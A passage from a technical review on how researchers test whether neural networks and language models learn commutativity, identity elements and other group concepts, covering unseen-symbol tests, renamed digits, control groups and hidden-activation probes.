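The comparison with 1/|G| assumes that the network spreads its guesses evenly over the whole group. Let p(c) be the share of questions g′⋆g to which the network answers c, and q(c) the corresponding share for g⋆g′. If the two answers are otherwise unrelated, they match with probability

Σ p(c)q(c), summed over all elements c

The chance rate equals 1/|G| if at least one of the distributions is even. But if the answers in both orders are spread evenly over the same ten elements of C₁₀₀, the chance rate is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10%. If the network gives one particular answer half of the time in both orders and spreads the rest evenly, the rate is about 25%. The correct answers are spread evenly, but the network's answers may well cluster when it wasn't trained on one of the operands. Researchers can estimate the chance rate directly by comparing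 the answer to g′⋆g with the answers to h⋆g′ for other elements h.

Even agreement above this rate has two possible explanations. The network may treat g′ as the same element in both positions, or it may largely ignore g′ and let the familiar operand g determine the answer, which is plausible if the weights for g′ are small. Withholding two elements would help distinguish these explanations. If g′₁⋆g and g⋆g′₂ get the same answer as often as g′₁⋆g and g⋆g′₁ do, the agreement does not depend on the unseen element being the same in both products.

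The result of this comparison is known in advance for a perceptron, which has separate input weights for the two positions. Both sets of weights stay random for a withheld element, so the second-position weights of g′₁ and g′₂ are interchangeable, and the expected agreement is the same in both comparisons. A perceptron can learn to treat familiar elements alike in both positions, which is part of commutativity, but it can't extend this to a new element because nothing in its training shows which two input units represent that element. A transformer uses one vector for both positions, so its result isn't known in advance.

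However, this design can produce agreement without any learning. An attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, and an average doesn't depend on order. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) explains that a single such layer without position information gives the same final output for any reordering of the earlier symbols. *Position Coupling* (2024) proves a similar result for arithmetic problems, where the output is the same from the equals sign onward. Before any training, a network of this kind would give the same output for both orders of every pair in every group.

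With a second layer, a network is no longer guaranteed to give the same answer when g and h are exchanged. In the sequence "g, h, =", the first position has access only to g, while the second has access to both operands. Irie shows that exchanging g and h therefore changes the vectors that the second layer averages. The transformers of Kvinge and colleagues have four attention blocks and position information, so their answers for the two orders don't have to match, but they may still tend to. Measuring untrained copies of the same networks would show how strong this tendency is before training. The untrained copies would need their own chance rate of agreement, because a network that gives the same answer to every input will match on every pair.

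### Groups in which order matters

An untrained copy of the network is only a partial control, because training itself changes a network. Networks trained on a non-abelian group are a better control, as they are for ordinary test questions. A perfect network trained on such a group would give the same answer for ab and ba exactly when a and b commute.

The number of commuting pairs in a group G follows from its number of conjugacy classes. The class of an element g contains all elements of the form h⁻¹⋆g⋆h, where h⁻¹ is the inverse of h. In S₅, these are all the permutations with the same pattern of cycles as g. If the class has s members, each member commutes with |G|/s elements, so the class contributes |G| commuting pairs. A group with k classes therefore has k|G| commuting pairs out of |G|², a share of k/|G|.

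| Group | Elements | Conjugacy classes | Ordered pairs that commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₃ | 6 | 3 | 50.0% |
| S₄ | 24 | 5 | 20.8% |
| D₃₀ | 60 | 18 | 30.0% |
| D₅₀ | 100 | 28 | 28.0% |
| S₅ | 120 | 7 | 5.8% |
| S₆ | 720 | 11 | 1.5% |

These are averages over all elements, and the share for a single withheld element can be quite different. In S₅, a permutation that swaps two objects commutes with 12 of the 120 elements, while one that moves all five objects in a single cycle commutes with only 5.

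D₅₀ would make a particularly good control for C₁₀₀, because both groups have 100 elements and the networks could be identical. Although 28% of all pairs in D₅₀ commute, a reflection commutes with only four elements. If the withheld element is a reflection, its product with each of the other 96 elements depends on the order. If transformers trained on D₅₀ gave the same answer for both orders of these 96 pairs as far above chance as transformers trained on C₁₀₀ do for their pairs, the architecture would be the likely explanation.

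Each experiment needs several withheld elements and many random starts. The 99 mirrored pairs in one run on C₁₀₀ all involve the same random vector for g′, so they aren't 99 independent pieces of evidence.

### Marcus and the training space

Marcus (1998) raised the difficulty with unseen elements in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, as part of a debate about whether the mind needs rules with variables, such as "for any x, the answer is x", or whether networks of simple units are enough. He distinguished new combinations of familiar features from inputs that contain a feature value absent from training. Only the first kind lies within what he called the training space. A question about a withheld element lies outside it, because it activates an input unit that was always off during training.

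One of Marcus's experiments comes close to the identity test. He trained networks to copy strings of ten binary digits. When he trained them on all 1,024 strings, they mastered the task. When he trained them only on even numbers, whose last digit is 0, they gave 0 as the last digit of odd numbers too. Changing the number of hidden units, the number of layers or the learning rate didn't help. In another experiment, he trained a network to predict the next word in sentences such as "a rose is a rose". When he then gave it "a blicket is a", it didn't predict "blicket".

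Marcus traced these failures to the learning rule. The rule doesn't change the weights leading from an inactive input unit, and it updates the weights leading to each output unit independently. Learning to copy 999 words therefore doesn't help the network copy the thousandth. The same problem occurs with symmetric relations, which resemble commutative operations. A person who hears that the sibling of Cain is Abel can infer that the sibling of Abel is Cain. A network with one unit per person can't make this inference about people it wasn't trained on.

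He acknowledged that the networks could represent the copying rule, since suitable weights exist, but training didn't find them. Their answers were still reasonable, because the last digit was always 0 in the training data. He concluded that people must have machinery for handling variables, perhaps implemented in a network with a different design.

Later work turned the argument into general theorems. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, consider a learner that sees two-letter words, rated good if the letters match and bad if they don't. No training word contains Y or Z, and the learner must then rate YY and YZ. Let τ be the change that swaps Y and Z in second position. It leaves the training data D as they were. If the learning method also has no built-in preference between the two letters, then, writing L(D, w) for the rating of word w after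 training on D,

L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY)

The learner must rate YY and YZ alike, even though only YY has matching letters. The 1/t limit rests on the same idea. When training starts from random weights, the two words have the same probability of receiving any given rating, as *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* (2023) makes explicit. One trained network may rate YY above YZ, but another is just as likely to do the opposite. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) therefore averages the ratings of new words over many trainings.

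A network's success on an unseen item can depend on how the item is encoded as much as on what the network has learned. Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers 40 times each. With one-hot codes, the networks showed no sign of distinguishing YY and ZZ from YZ and ZY. When each letter instead turned on three of the 26 units, they rated YY and ZZ higher on average. Y and Z could then share units with familiar letters, so training had already adjusted some of the relevant weights.

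### Transformers can compare new symbols more easily than copy them

Marcus was criticizing the networks of the 1990s. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) confirms his criticism for perceptrons but shows that it applies only partly to transformers.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues describe tasks by templates, in which Greek letters stand for arbitrary symbols. For example, the template αα with label +1 and the template αβ with label −1 define the task of telling whether two symbols are the same. Training uses one set of symbols and testing another. They prove that perceptrons fail on the new symbols when the templates contain only Greek letters and have different labels. More training data doesn't help, and neither does switching from plain gradient descent to Adam, a popular variant. The proof relies on exchanging the untrained weights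 of unseen symbols.

A transformer can succeed because attention compares the vectors at different positions. Two copies of a symbol have the same vector even if the symbol is new, so the network can detect the match. For a very wide one-layer transformer in which only the last layer is trained, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error on new symbols is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

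Here n is the number of training examples, C is a constant that depends on the task and the network, and δ controls the chance of exceeding the limit. The diversity ρ is high when no single symbol appears in a large share of the examples. The guarantee is useful only when both n and ρ are large. In the experiments, even simple tasks needed a surprising amount of data.

The labels in this theorem are numbers. The task is harder when the answer is an unseen symbol, as in the template α with answer α, which requires the network to copy its input. Boix-Adserà and colleagues study a transformer with a single attention layer that uses the same vector for a symbol in the input and output. They prove that, as the number of vector components grows, training on familiar symbols initially makes almost no progress on new ones. The first training steps change the weights mainly along the directions of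 the vectors in the training data. A new random vector with many components is nearly perpendicular to all of these, so learning to copy A, B and C has little effect on copying D. This second theorem covers only the beginning of training, but in their experiments, trained transformers also got worse at copying new symbols as the number of components grew.

The remedy adds one trainable number b to each attention head. The head normally multiplies the vectors it reads by a learned matrix, and the change adds to that matrix b times the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Increasing b to copy A better also improves the copying of D. A second number per head makes it easier to compare symbols. The two changes together cut the data needed for several template tasks by about a factor of ten. They also made GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, slightly better at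 predicting Wikipedia text, while adding only 288 parameters.

In this notation, the rule for the identity element consists of the templates α⋆e and e⋆α, both with answer α. The test on withheld elements is therefore a copying task, a kind of task ordinary transformers are weak at. A group also provides few training examples of the rule. If five elements of C₁₀₀ are withheld, at most 95 can take the place of α, with one training product in each order. The agreement test is less demanding because the network only has to give the same answer twice, and that answer is usually an element it saw in training.

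### When unseen symbols become indistinguishable

Shared vectors remove the 1/t limit, but they create another problem if the withheld elements never occur as answers. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) found that the output vectors of unseen symbols become almost identical during training. If the input uses the same vectors, the network can't easily distinguish the symbols there either.

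They prove a version of this for gradient descent with weight decay. Let Wᵢ and Wⱼ be the output vectors of two symbols that are never the correct answer. After a training step, the distance between them is at most

(1 − λη + ηr²p) × the previous distance

where λ is the strength of weight decay, η the learning rate, r the greatest possible length of the final hidden vector, and p the highest probability that the network gives to either symbol on any training example. The distance is sure to shrink whenever r²p is less than λ. As the network learns the training data, p approaches zero, so weight decay gradually removes the random differences between the two vectors.

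Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Lazić and colleagues also saw the vectors of unseen symbols become unusually similar without it. λ is then zero, so the formula no longer guarantees any shrinking. Every training example probably contributes by pushing the vectors of all these symbols in the same direction, away from the current hidden vector. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW.

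The experiments used logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?", with up to 20 symbols and 40 rules. The networks had ten layers and learned to write out the deductions before answering, so they had to copy symbols as well as compare them. Lazić and colleagues drew the symbols for training from sets of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 and kept another 100 for testing. All the networks did well on familiar symbols, but the standard ones failed if even one symbol in the problem was new, either ignoring it or writing a familiar symbol in its place.

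To make copying easier, they added attention heads that carry input vectors directly to the output. With the largest set of training symbols, this was enough to solve problems with one new symbol. Networks trained on 600 or 2,400 symbols also solved these problems early in training but later lost the ability, so testing only the finished network could miss this earlier success. When every symbol was new, the extra heads didn't help on their own, whatever the size of the training set, because copying a symbol is not much use if its vector is nearly the same as all the others.

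Preventing the collapse did help. Lazić and colleagues tried three ways of treating the vectors:

| Treatment of the vectors | Results on problems with only new symbols |
|---|---|
| Fixed at their random starting values | Networks generalised with or without the copying heads, which raised accuracy or reduced the variety of symbols needed |
| Reset to random values every 100 steps | Networks generalised if they had enough variety, copying heads or both |
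| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps only | Standard networks lost the ability when the resets stopped; those with copying heads kept it, except with the smallest set of symbols |

The last result is surprising because the vectors of the unseen symbols became similar again after the resets stopped. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.9. Similar vectors therefore make the task harder but not always impossible, and Lazić and colleagues suggest that the copying heads focused sharply enough to tell the symbols apart.

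Lazić and colleagues found traces of the same collapse in Gemma 3, Google's family of language models, whose vocabulary includes 99 deliberately unused symbols. In the smallest model, the average similarity was 0.78 among the unused symbols and 0.09 among ordinary ones. In the largest, it was 0.24 and 0.01. When they trained the smallest model further on logic problems, it reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with letters or adjectives as symbols but needed about 5,000 steps with the unused ones. This is consistent with the collapse causing lasting harm to learning, although letters and adjectives also have the advantage of having appeared in the model's earlier training.

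### A fairer identity test

These findings suggest how to build an identity test that a network could pass. The network would use the same vectors for inputs and outputs, and the test would withhold elements only as operands. The withheld elements would still occur as answers, so training would adjust their vectors and keep them distinct. The group would be large, to give the network more examples of the identity rule, and the network might also have heads that make copying easier.

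Such heads could also produce false successes, since a network with a strong tendency to copy might answer g′ to every question about g′. The test should therefore include products of g′ with elements other than the identity e, because a network that has learned the identity rule should answer g′ only when the other operand is e. Failure would still be hard to interpret, because the network might have learned the rule but be unable to apply it to a vector it has never received as an input. Researchers can avoid this problem by withholding particular arrangements of familiar elements, or by changing what the symbols mean from one sequence to the next so that the network trains on every symbol.

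## Tests on new arrangements and new names of familiar elements

In a milder test, every element occurs in the training data and only the arrangement is new. A failure is then easier to interpret, because training has adjusted the weights for every element. Chang, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, tested commutativity and the identity element this way. They trained a network with GPT-2's architecture from random weights, so that it couldn't use arithmetic learned from text. The network received sums modulo 7, 11 or 13, with one symbol for each number, and had to answer without writing intermediate steps.

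### One order in training, the others in the test

The commutativity test uses collections of six nonzero numbers. Modulo 7, for example, the training data contain 6 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 2 = 3, and the test contains the same numbers in other orders, such as 2 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 6. A network that has learned that order doesn't matter can reuse the answer. It can learn this from other collections, such as 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, which appear in the training data in many orders.

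For the identity test, the training data contain 5 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 3 = 3, and the test inserts a zero in each of the six possible positions. For other five-term sums, the training data contain the original and all six versions with a zero. Chang and colleagues never split the six versions of one sum between training and test, because the network could then have answered 0 + 5 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 3 by reordering 5 + 0 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 3, without having learned that adding zero leaves a sum unchanged.

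The commutativity test also covers some uses of associativity. Swapping the operands of a single addition uses only commutativity, but turning (a + b) + c into (a + c) + b uses both.

### Controls for arithmetic and for ignoring order everywhere

A network could pass both tests by adding the numbers. It could also pass by ignoring order and zeros in every problem, whatever the operation. Chang and colleagues therefore trained the same network on four further operations:

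| Operation | Answer | Does order matter? | Effect of inserting a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | the sum modulo n | no | none |
| ⊕ | an arbitrary symbol, fixed for each collection of terms | no | none |
| ⊖ | how often one reaches 0 when counting upward from each term to the next, modulo n | yes | sometimes changes the answer |
| ◁ | the first term | yes | changes the answer if the zero comes first |
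| ▷ | the last term | yes | changes the answer if the zero comes last |

The answers for ⊕ are random, so arithmetic doesn't help. A network can answer a test question about ⊕ only by recalling the answer to the same terms in another order or without the zero. A network that ignores order everywhere loses marks on the last three operations. For ⊖, counting up from 5 to 3 reaches 0 but counting up from 3 to 5 doesn't, so the answer is the number of times a term is followed by one that isn't larger.

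The control is weaker for the identity. Only a zero in first place changes the answer for ◁, so a network that skipped every zero would be right for five of the six positions and score about 83% on those questions. The trained network eventually did much better, reaching 99% or more on every operation.

The training set contained K examples for each of four categories (commutativity and identity for + and for ⊕) and 2K for each of the other three operations. The network learned ◁ and ▷ with the least data. It reached about 100% accuracy on ⊖ and on both identity categories at around K = 1,000, but needed 10,000 to 20,000 examples per category to exceed 99% on commutativity.

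The difference is large but unsurprising. The identity rule removes one symbol, and seven examples fully illustrate it for each five-term sum, so 1,000 examples can fully cover at most 142 sums, whereas six different numbers can be ordered in 720 ways. The modulus affects how impressive the commutativity result is. There are 46,656 ordered lists of six nonzero numbers modulo 7, so 10,000 examples are more than a fifth of them. Modulo 13, there are 2,985,984 such lists, and even 20,000 examples are less than 1% of them.

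With modulus 7 and K = 3,000, the network memorised its whole training set but still did poorly on new orders. In the agreement test on unseen elements, a transformer might give the same answer in both orders because of its design. That is less of a concern here, because if the design were enough, the network wouldn't have needed so many examples.

### What the two tests leave open

The network did no better on + than on ⊕. Chang and colleagues conclude that it relied on the two laws rather than calculation, and they suggest that language models can't learn to calculate when the input doesn't specify numerical values. That suggestion is too strong, because Gu and colleagues' networks learned addition modulo 97 from scrambled labels, which also contain no numerical values.

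Even the first claim needs a test on collections that never appear in training in any order. Every collection in the commutativity test appears in training in at least one order, so a network that can add has little advantage over one that has memorized the answer. On new collections, a network would have to calculate the answers for + and guess those for ⊕.

The identity result may show only that the network learned to skip a symbol. For ⊕, there is nothing more to learn, because its answers are arbitrary and Chang and colleagues could have made 4 the symbol that has no effect. The network did have to learn when to skip zero, since a zero can matter for the other three operations, and it applied the rule to sums it hadn't seen with a zero. In terms of inputs and outputs, this behavior is the identity law.

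For addition, however, zero is also related to the other elements. Modulo 7, 3 + 4 = 0, so inserting both 3 and 4 into a sum doesn't change the result either. A network could treat 0 as a blank without having learned this or connected the 0 it skips in a question with the 0 it gives as an answer. Inserting pairs of inverses would therefore test whether the network treats zero as a member of the group, although a network that had learned to add would also pass.

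### How similar the hidden states are

Chang and colleagues also measured whether the hidden activations ignore order and zeros. Let s₁, …, sₘ be the activations in one layer for m orders of the same terms, and let sᵢₖ be the k-th component of sᵢ. For an operation ⊙, they add up the standard deviations of all the components:

S_std(⊙) = Σₖ std(s₁ₖ, …, sₘₖ)

They then subtract the value for an operation ⊙′ that lacks commutativity:

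S_com(+, ⊙′) = S_std(+) − S_std(⊙′)

A negative S_com means that reordering the terms changes the activations less for + than for ⊙′. For the identity, they compare the activations s̄ for the sum without a zero with the activations s₁, …, sₘ for the versions with one:

S_dist(⊙) = Σₖ Σᵢ |sᵢₖ − s̄ₖ|

S_ide(+, ⊙′) = S_dist(+) − S_dist(⊙′)

Both measures became more negative as the training set grew and accuracy improved. Chang and colleagues also prove that a transformer's weights can make the final activations exactly equal in these cases, but only for operations that obey the laws. They construct these weights by hand, so the proof doesn't show that training produces them.

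Some of the change in the two measures would occur in any accurate network, because activations near the output reflect the answer, and different orders under ◁ often have different answers. Comparing only orders under ◁ that begin with the same term would remove the difference in answers. The measures also depend on the size of the activations. If all the activations for + were half as large as those for ◁, S_com would be negative even if reordering had the same relative effect on both.

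### Swapping the operands in language models

The integers under addition form an infinite abelian group with 0 as its identity, so researchers can ask similar questions of language models trained on text. They usually can't check which sums the training text contained, but most sums of long numbers were almost certainly not in it.

In an early test, *Basic Arithmetic Properties in the Space of Language Model Prompts* (Krubiński, 2023) compared models' average accuracy with the operands in different orders. Each prompt contained three worked examples followed by a question, which was a sum of two or three numbers or a product of two. Averaged over tasks and six models with 2.7 to 175 billion parameters, accuracy was 20.6% with the operands in random order, 20.5% in sorted order and 20.9% in reverse-sorted order. The largest model, OpenAI's davinci-002, scored about 99% on addition in every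 order.

A model can have the same average accuracy in both orders and still produce many violations. If it answers half the questions correctly in each order, it could be right in both orders for half the pairs, or in exactly one order for every pair. With accuracy p in both orders, the share of pairs with exactly one correct answer can be anything from 0 to twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. This share is at most 2% at 99% accuracy, so the result for davinci-002 is informative, but it could be as high as 40% at 20% accuracy.

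In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (posted April 2025, revised September 2025), Yan, Lu and colleagues compared models' answers within pairs of questions, A + B and B + A. They used 50,000 pairs, with numbers up to 2⁶⁴ (20 digits), and asked each question ten times. They recorded a violation when a model was right in one order and wrong in the other in at least five of the ten samples, and separately recorded when this happened in all ten. The table shows the results at temperature 0.7, a setting that makes answers vary between samples.

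| Model | Accuracy | Violations in at least 5 of 10 samples | Violations in all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 1,678 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 3,232 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.2% | 5,402 | 432 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.6% | 4,546 | 253 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 5,086 | 1,771 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0% | 3,961 | 151 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96.1% | 812 | 25 |

At temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, the counts for the three smallest models under the five-sample rule were much higher, at 11,918 for Llama 3 8B (24% of the pairs), 13,324 for Llama 3.1 8B (27%) and 7,442 for Qwen2.5 7B (15%). However, the study's abstract gives a maximum of 20%.

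A model that makes mistakes will produce violations even if it doesn't treat order as important. If it answers a fraction a of questions correctly and its errors in the two orders are independent, A + B will be right and B + A wrong in a(1 − a) of the pairs, and exactly one order will be right in 2a(1 − a). For Qwen2.5 7B, these fractions are about 14% and 28%, compared with 15% observed at temperature 0. Yan and colleagues count violations in both directions in their text, but in only one direction in their table caption. If the 15% covers one direction, violations were about as common as independent errors would produce, and if it covers both, they were about half as common. The two small Llama models show the same pattern.

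The violations in all ten samples are stronger evidence that order affected the answer, because random variation between samples would rarely produce them. For Llama 3.3 70B, they make up 3.5% of the pairs. A useful control would keep the order and make a trivial change to the wording. If that change turned as many consistently right answers into consistently wrong ones as reordering did, the model would be sensitive to small changes in general, not to order in particular.

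The measure also does not count pairs with two wrong answers. A model that fails every question has no violations, so the counts for the weakest models are hard to interpret. Symmetric consistency, by contrast, would show whether a model gives the same wrong answer in both orders.

The mistakes models make suggest why order sometimes matters. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most errors were of two kinds. In one, the model carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. In the other, it misaligned the two numbers before adding. The two kinds accounted for 87.9% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

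The carrying errors looked largely like independent accidents. If each close call goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n close calls avoids these errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Such accidents can make a model right in one order and wrong in the other even if its method treats the two numbers alike. When models other than GPT-5 made shifting errors, the order did matter, because they nearly always shifted the second number to the right, as if the first were longer. Bie and colleagues suggest this reflects the habit of writing the longer number first. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) similarly reports that a small model, gemma-2-2b, uses different internal components depending on which number has more digits.

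### Giving the digits new names

A person who understands addition can still add if the digits 0 to 9 become ten other symbols, although more slowly. Yan and colleagues tested whether language models can too. Their results, for models from 2024 and 2025, include these:

| Model | Ordinary digits | Renamed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 94.9% | 14.2% |
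| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental, thinking) | 99.2% | 56.0% |

The study's abstract reports 73.8–99.8% accuracy on ordinary sums and at most 7.5% on renamed ones. But 7.5% is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, and several other models scored higher. The two highest scores in the table came from models trained to reason at length before answering.

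The test requires more than accepting new names. The prompt lists the sums of single symbols without saying which digit each symbol stands for. One example is e + h = du, where u, d, h and e stand for 0, 1, 4 and 6. The prompt then explains how to align two strings, add them column by column and carry. The list contains 55 sums, each in only one order, so a model that needs h + e has to find e + h. The symbols also appear without spaces, as in "dcce", and a token can contain several letters, so a model may not receive each symbol separately.

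Yan and colleagues conclude that models add by matching patterns and haven't learned the rules. But a model that had learned the rules and applied them unreliably could also score very low on long sums. They publish Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by number of digits. The right-hand column of the table below shows the expected accuracy if the model got each column of a sum right with probability 0.745, independently of the others. This probability reproduces the result for the shortest sums, and the other predictions use the middle of each digit range.

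| Digits | Published accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| 4–6 | 24.3% | 22.9% |
| 7–9 | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| 10–12 | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 13–16 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 18–20 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The close match suggests a procedure that makes frequent errors rather than one that breaks down at a certain length. However, another of their tables, for what it describes as the same model, gives an accuracy of 29.1% for one to three digits and 0.07% for four to six. That drop is much too steep for a constant error rate. In both tables, the overall score depends heavily on the length of the sums.

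Yan and colleagues also note that many models did worse on ordinary sums of numbers with four to six digits than on those with eight to ten. They wouldn't expect this from a model that follows one rule. The way a model divides numbers into tokens could also cause such unevenness. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5, whose tokens contain up to three digits, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

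### A missing concept or unfamiliar notation?

A renaming test requires two abilities that Ni (2026) separates in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*. The model must connect a written numeral with its value, including when the same value appears in another form, and it must do the arithmetic correctly. A model that lacks either ability will fail, so a low score doesn't show which is missing.

Models score much higher when the new notation is much easier. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) gave models a key that listed the new symbol for each digit, put spaces between symbols and accepted answers in ordinary digits. The test used five sums of numbers with three to five digits, each repeated ten times. When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, GPT-4o answered 94% correctly, DeepSeek-R1 96%, and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-V3 100%. In the test by Yan and colleagues,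 GPT-4o scored 9.6% and DeepSeek-V3 16.1%.

These models can therefore add numbers with renamed digits under favourable conditions. The sums were shorter, the spacing was different and the key let the models translate back into ordinary digits, so the comparison doesn't show which of these conditions matters most. Even translating requires the model to recognise that the new symbols express the same numbers.

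Accuracy can also fall when the new symbols already have familiar meanings. When the symbols were words that together formed a question with a one-word answer, such as one about the capital of France, accuracy fell to 94% for o1, 88% for DeepSeek-V3 and 40% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. (The published scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are identical in four of the five conditions, which may be an error.) The same models had solved the same sums almost perfectly with meaningless symbols, so the decline is better evidence of distraction than of a missing rule for addition, although De Leeuw and colleagues take it as evidence that the models have no genuine reasoning capacity. Yan and colleagues found similar interference when they used the ordinary digits as new names for one another. On sums of one to three digits, Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.3%, compared with 55.4% when the new names were letters.

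Real numeral systems provide a less artificial test. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, wrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 scripts other than the usual one, including Devanagari, Thai and Tamil. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B could usually translate numbers from these scripts, with average accuracies between 77% and 92%, but their accuracy on arithmetic fell by about 66–87% on average. The models could often translate the numerals and calculate with ordinary ones, but failed to combine the two abilities.

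Listing which symbol stood for which digit helped more than any other change to the prompt, and Reddy and colleagues describe the improvement as large. Their statistical model leaves out Gemini and five of the scripts. In that model, a prompt in the matching language with a list of digits multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8, while writing the numbers in Devanagari divided them by about 7. Accuracy was also lower when a script needed more tokens per digit, which again suggests that part of the difficulty lies in reading the input.

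Training can make a model's skill more dependent on notation. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on correct solutions to ordinary sums. Its accuracy rose from 83% to 97% on ordinary sums but fell from 0.6% to zero on renamed ones. Training on renamed sums instead raised accuracy on those to 31% and reduced accuracy on ordinary sums to zero. If the model had used one procedure for both notations, improving it in one should have helped in the other. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) offers more favourable evidence from inside another small model, Llama 3 8B, where it finds signs of successive stages of calculation.

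Newer models can still have trouble with unfamiliar notation. *PermuFormer* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 150 problems about permutations of 5, 8 or 11 objects. The models received an explanation of the special syntax and could write answers of any length, but their accuracy was only moderate. The PermuFormer network, which was trained on this syntax, solved all the sampled problems with mid-sized permutations. *PermuFormer* notes that the comparison is imperfect because the syntax was new only to the language models.

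For the stronger models, the evidence fits difficulty with notation better than a missing concept of addition. A model without the concept shouldn't succeed when given a key and short sums. But these failures could still count against the models if having a concept means being able to use it in any notation without help. Researchers could locate the difficulty by testing one model on sums of several lengths, each with and without a key and with and without spaces.

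## Similarity and linear probes in hidden activations

Networks that give identical answers may store and combine the operands in different ways. Kvinge and colleagues therefore also look for concepts in hidden activations. For commutativity, they compare a network's activations for g⋆h with its activations for h⋆g. For subgroups, they train a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether both operands belong to the subgroup. They could not think of a structure in the activations that would correspond to the identity element, so they have no such test for it.

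### How similar mirrored questions are inside the network

Let vₖ(g, h) be the activations in layer k when the network receives g and h. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is

cos(v, w) = v·w / (|v| |w|)

where v·w is the sum of the products of matching components and |v| is the length of v. Symmetric representational similarity at layer k is the average of cos(vₖ(g, h), vₖ(h, g)) over the mirrored pairs in the test set.

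Equal answers alone can make activations similar, so Kvinge and colleagues calculate the same average for other pairs of questions with equal answers, such as 3 + 5 and 60 + 48 in C₁₀₀. In five transformers trained on C₁₀₀, activations were more similar for mirrored questions than for these other pairs. They consider this weak evidence for commutativity on its own, but more persuasive alongside the consistency results.

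As with the consistency scores, the comparison controls for the answer but not for the operands. Only the mirrored questions share both operands, so a transformer could represent them more similarly for that reason alone.

For example, suppose that the activations at the equals sign are a weighted sum of the operands' vectors, a·x_g + b·x_h, which is roughly what one attention layer produces. If the vectors of different elements are perpendicular and equally long, the similarity of two mirrored questions is

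2ab / (a² + b²)

The similarity of two mirrored questions is 1 when the weights are equal and still 0.92 when they are 0.6 and 0.4. Two questions with no operand in common have a similarity of 0, even if they have the same answer. The calculation doesn't depend on the group operation, so mirrored questions in S₅ would score just as high, even though most of them have different answers.

To separate the two influences, one needs all four of these kinds of pair:

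| | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Same operands** | mirrored questions whose operands commute | mirrored questions whose operands don't commute |
| **Different operands** | other questions with equal answers | unrelated questions |

C₁₀₀ has no mirrored questions with different answers, so the top right cell is empty. Researchers could fill it by training the same transformer on D₅₀ and measuring the similarity of such pairs there. If they were as similar as mirrored questions are in C₁₀₀, the shared operands would explain the result. Chang and colleagues' measure S_com controls for this by subtracting the value for an operation in which order matters.

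A perceptron would be a cleaner test than a transformer, because it has separate input units for the two positions, which don't make mirrored questions especially similar before training. If the activations for mirrored questions became more similar than those for equal-value questions during training, the network would have learned to treat mirrored questions alike. Even then, it might only have learned to represent each element the same way in both positions, which could also be useful in a non-abelian group.

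The absolute size of a cosine similarity means little. Kvinge and colleagues' perceptrons use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so the cosine similarity between two activation vectors can't be negative. In a wide layer of such units with random weights, two questions with no active input unit in common have a similarity of about a third. Subtracting the average activation from every vector would remove most of this baseline similarity.

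### Probing for subgroups

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations, without changing the network. For a yes-or-no property, it calculates w·v + b from the activations v and predicts "yes" if the result is positive. Training chooses the weights w and the number b.

Kvinge and colleagues label each question by whether both operands belong to a subgroup H, then train a separate probe on each layer. As a control, they train probes to recognise a random subset R that has as many elements as H but isn't a subgroup. If the probes do better on H than on R, the researchers take this as evidence that the network's activations capture the subgroup.

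The control is necessary because a perceptron's input already identifies both operands. A probe can add up the input units for members of H in both positions and predict "yes" if the total is above 1.5, which happens only when both operands are in H. The same method works for any subset. In a transformer, the probe reads the activations at the equals sign, which are initially the same for every question. But once attention has copied enough information about the operands to that position, the probe may also be able to recognise any subset.

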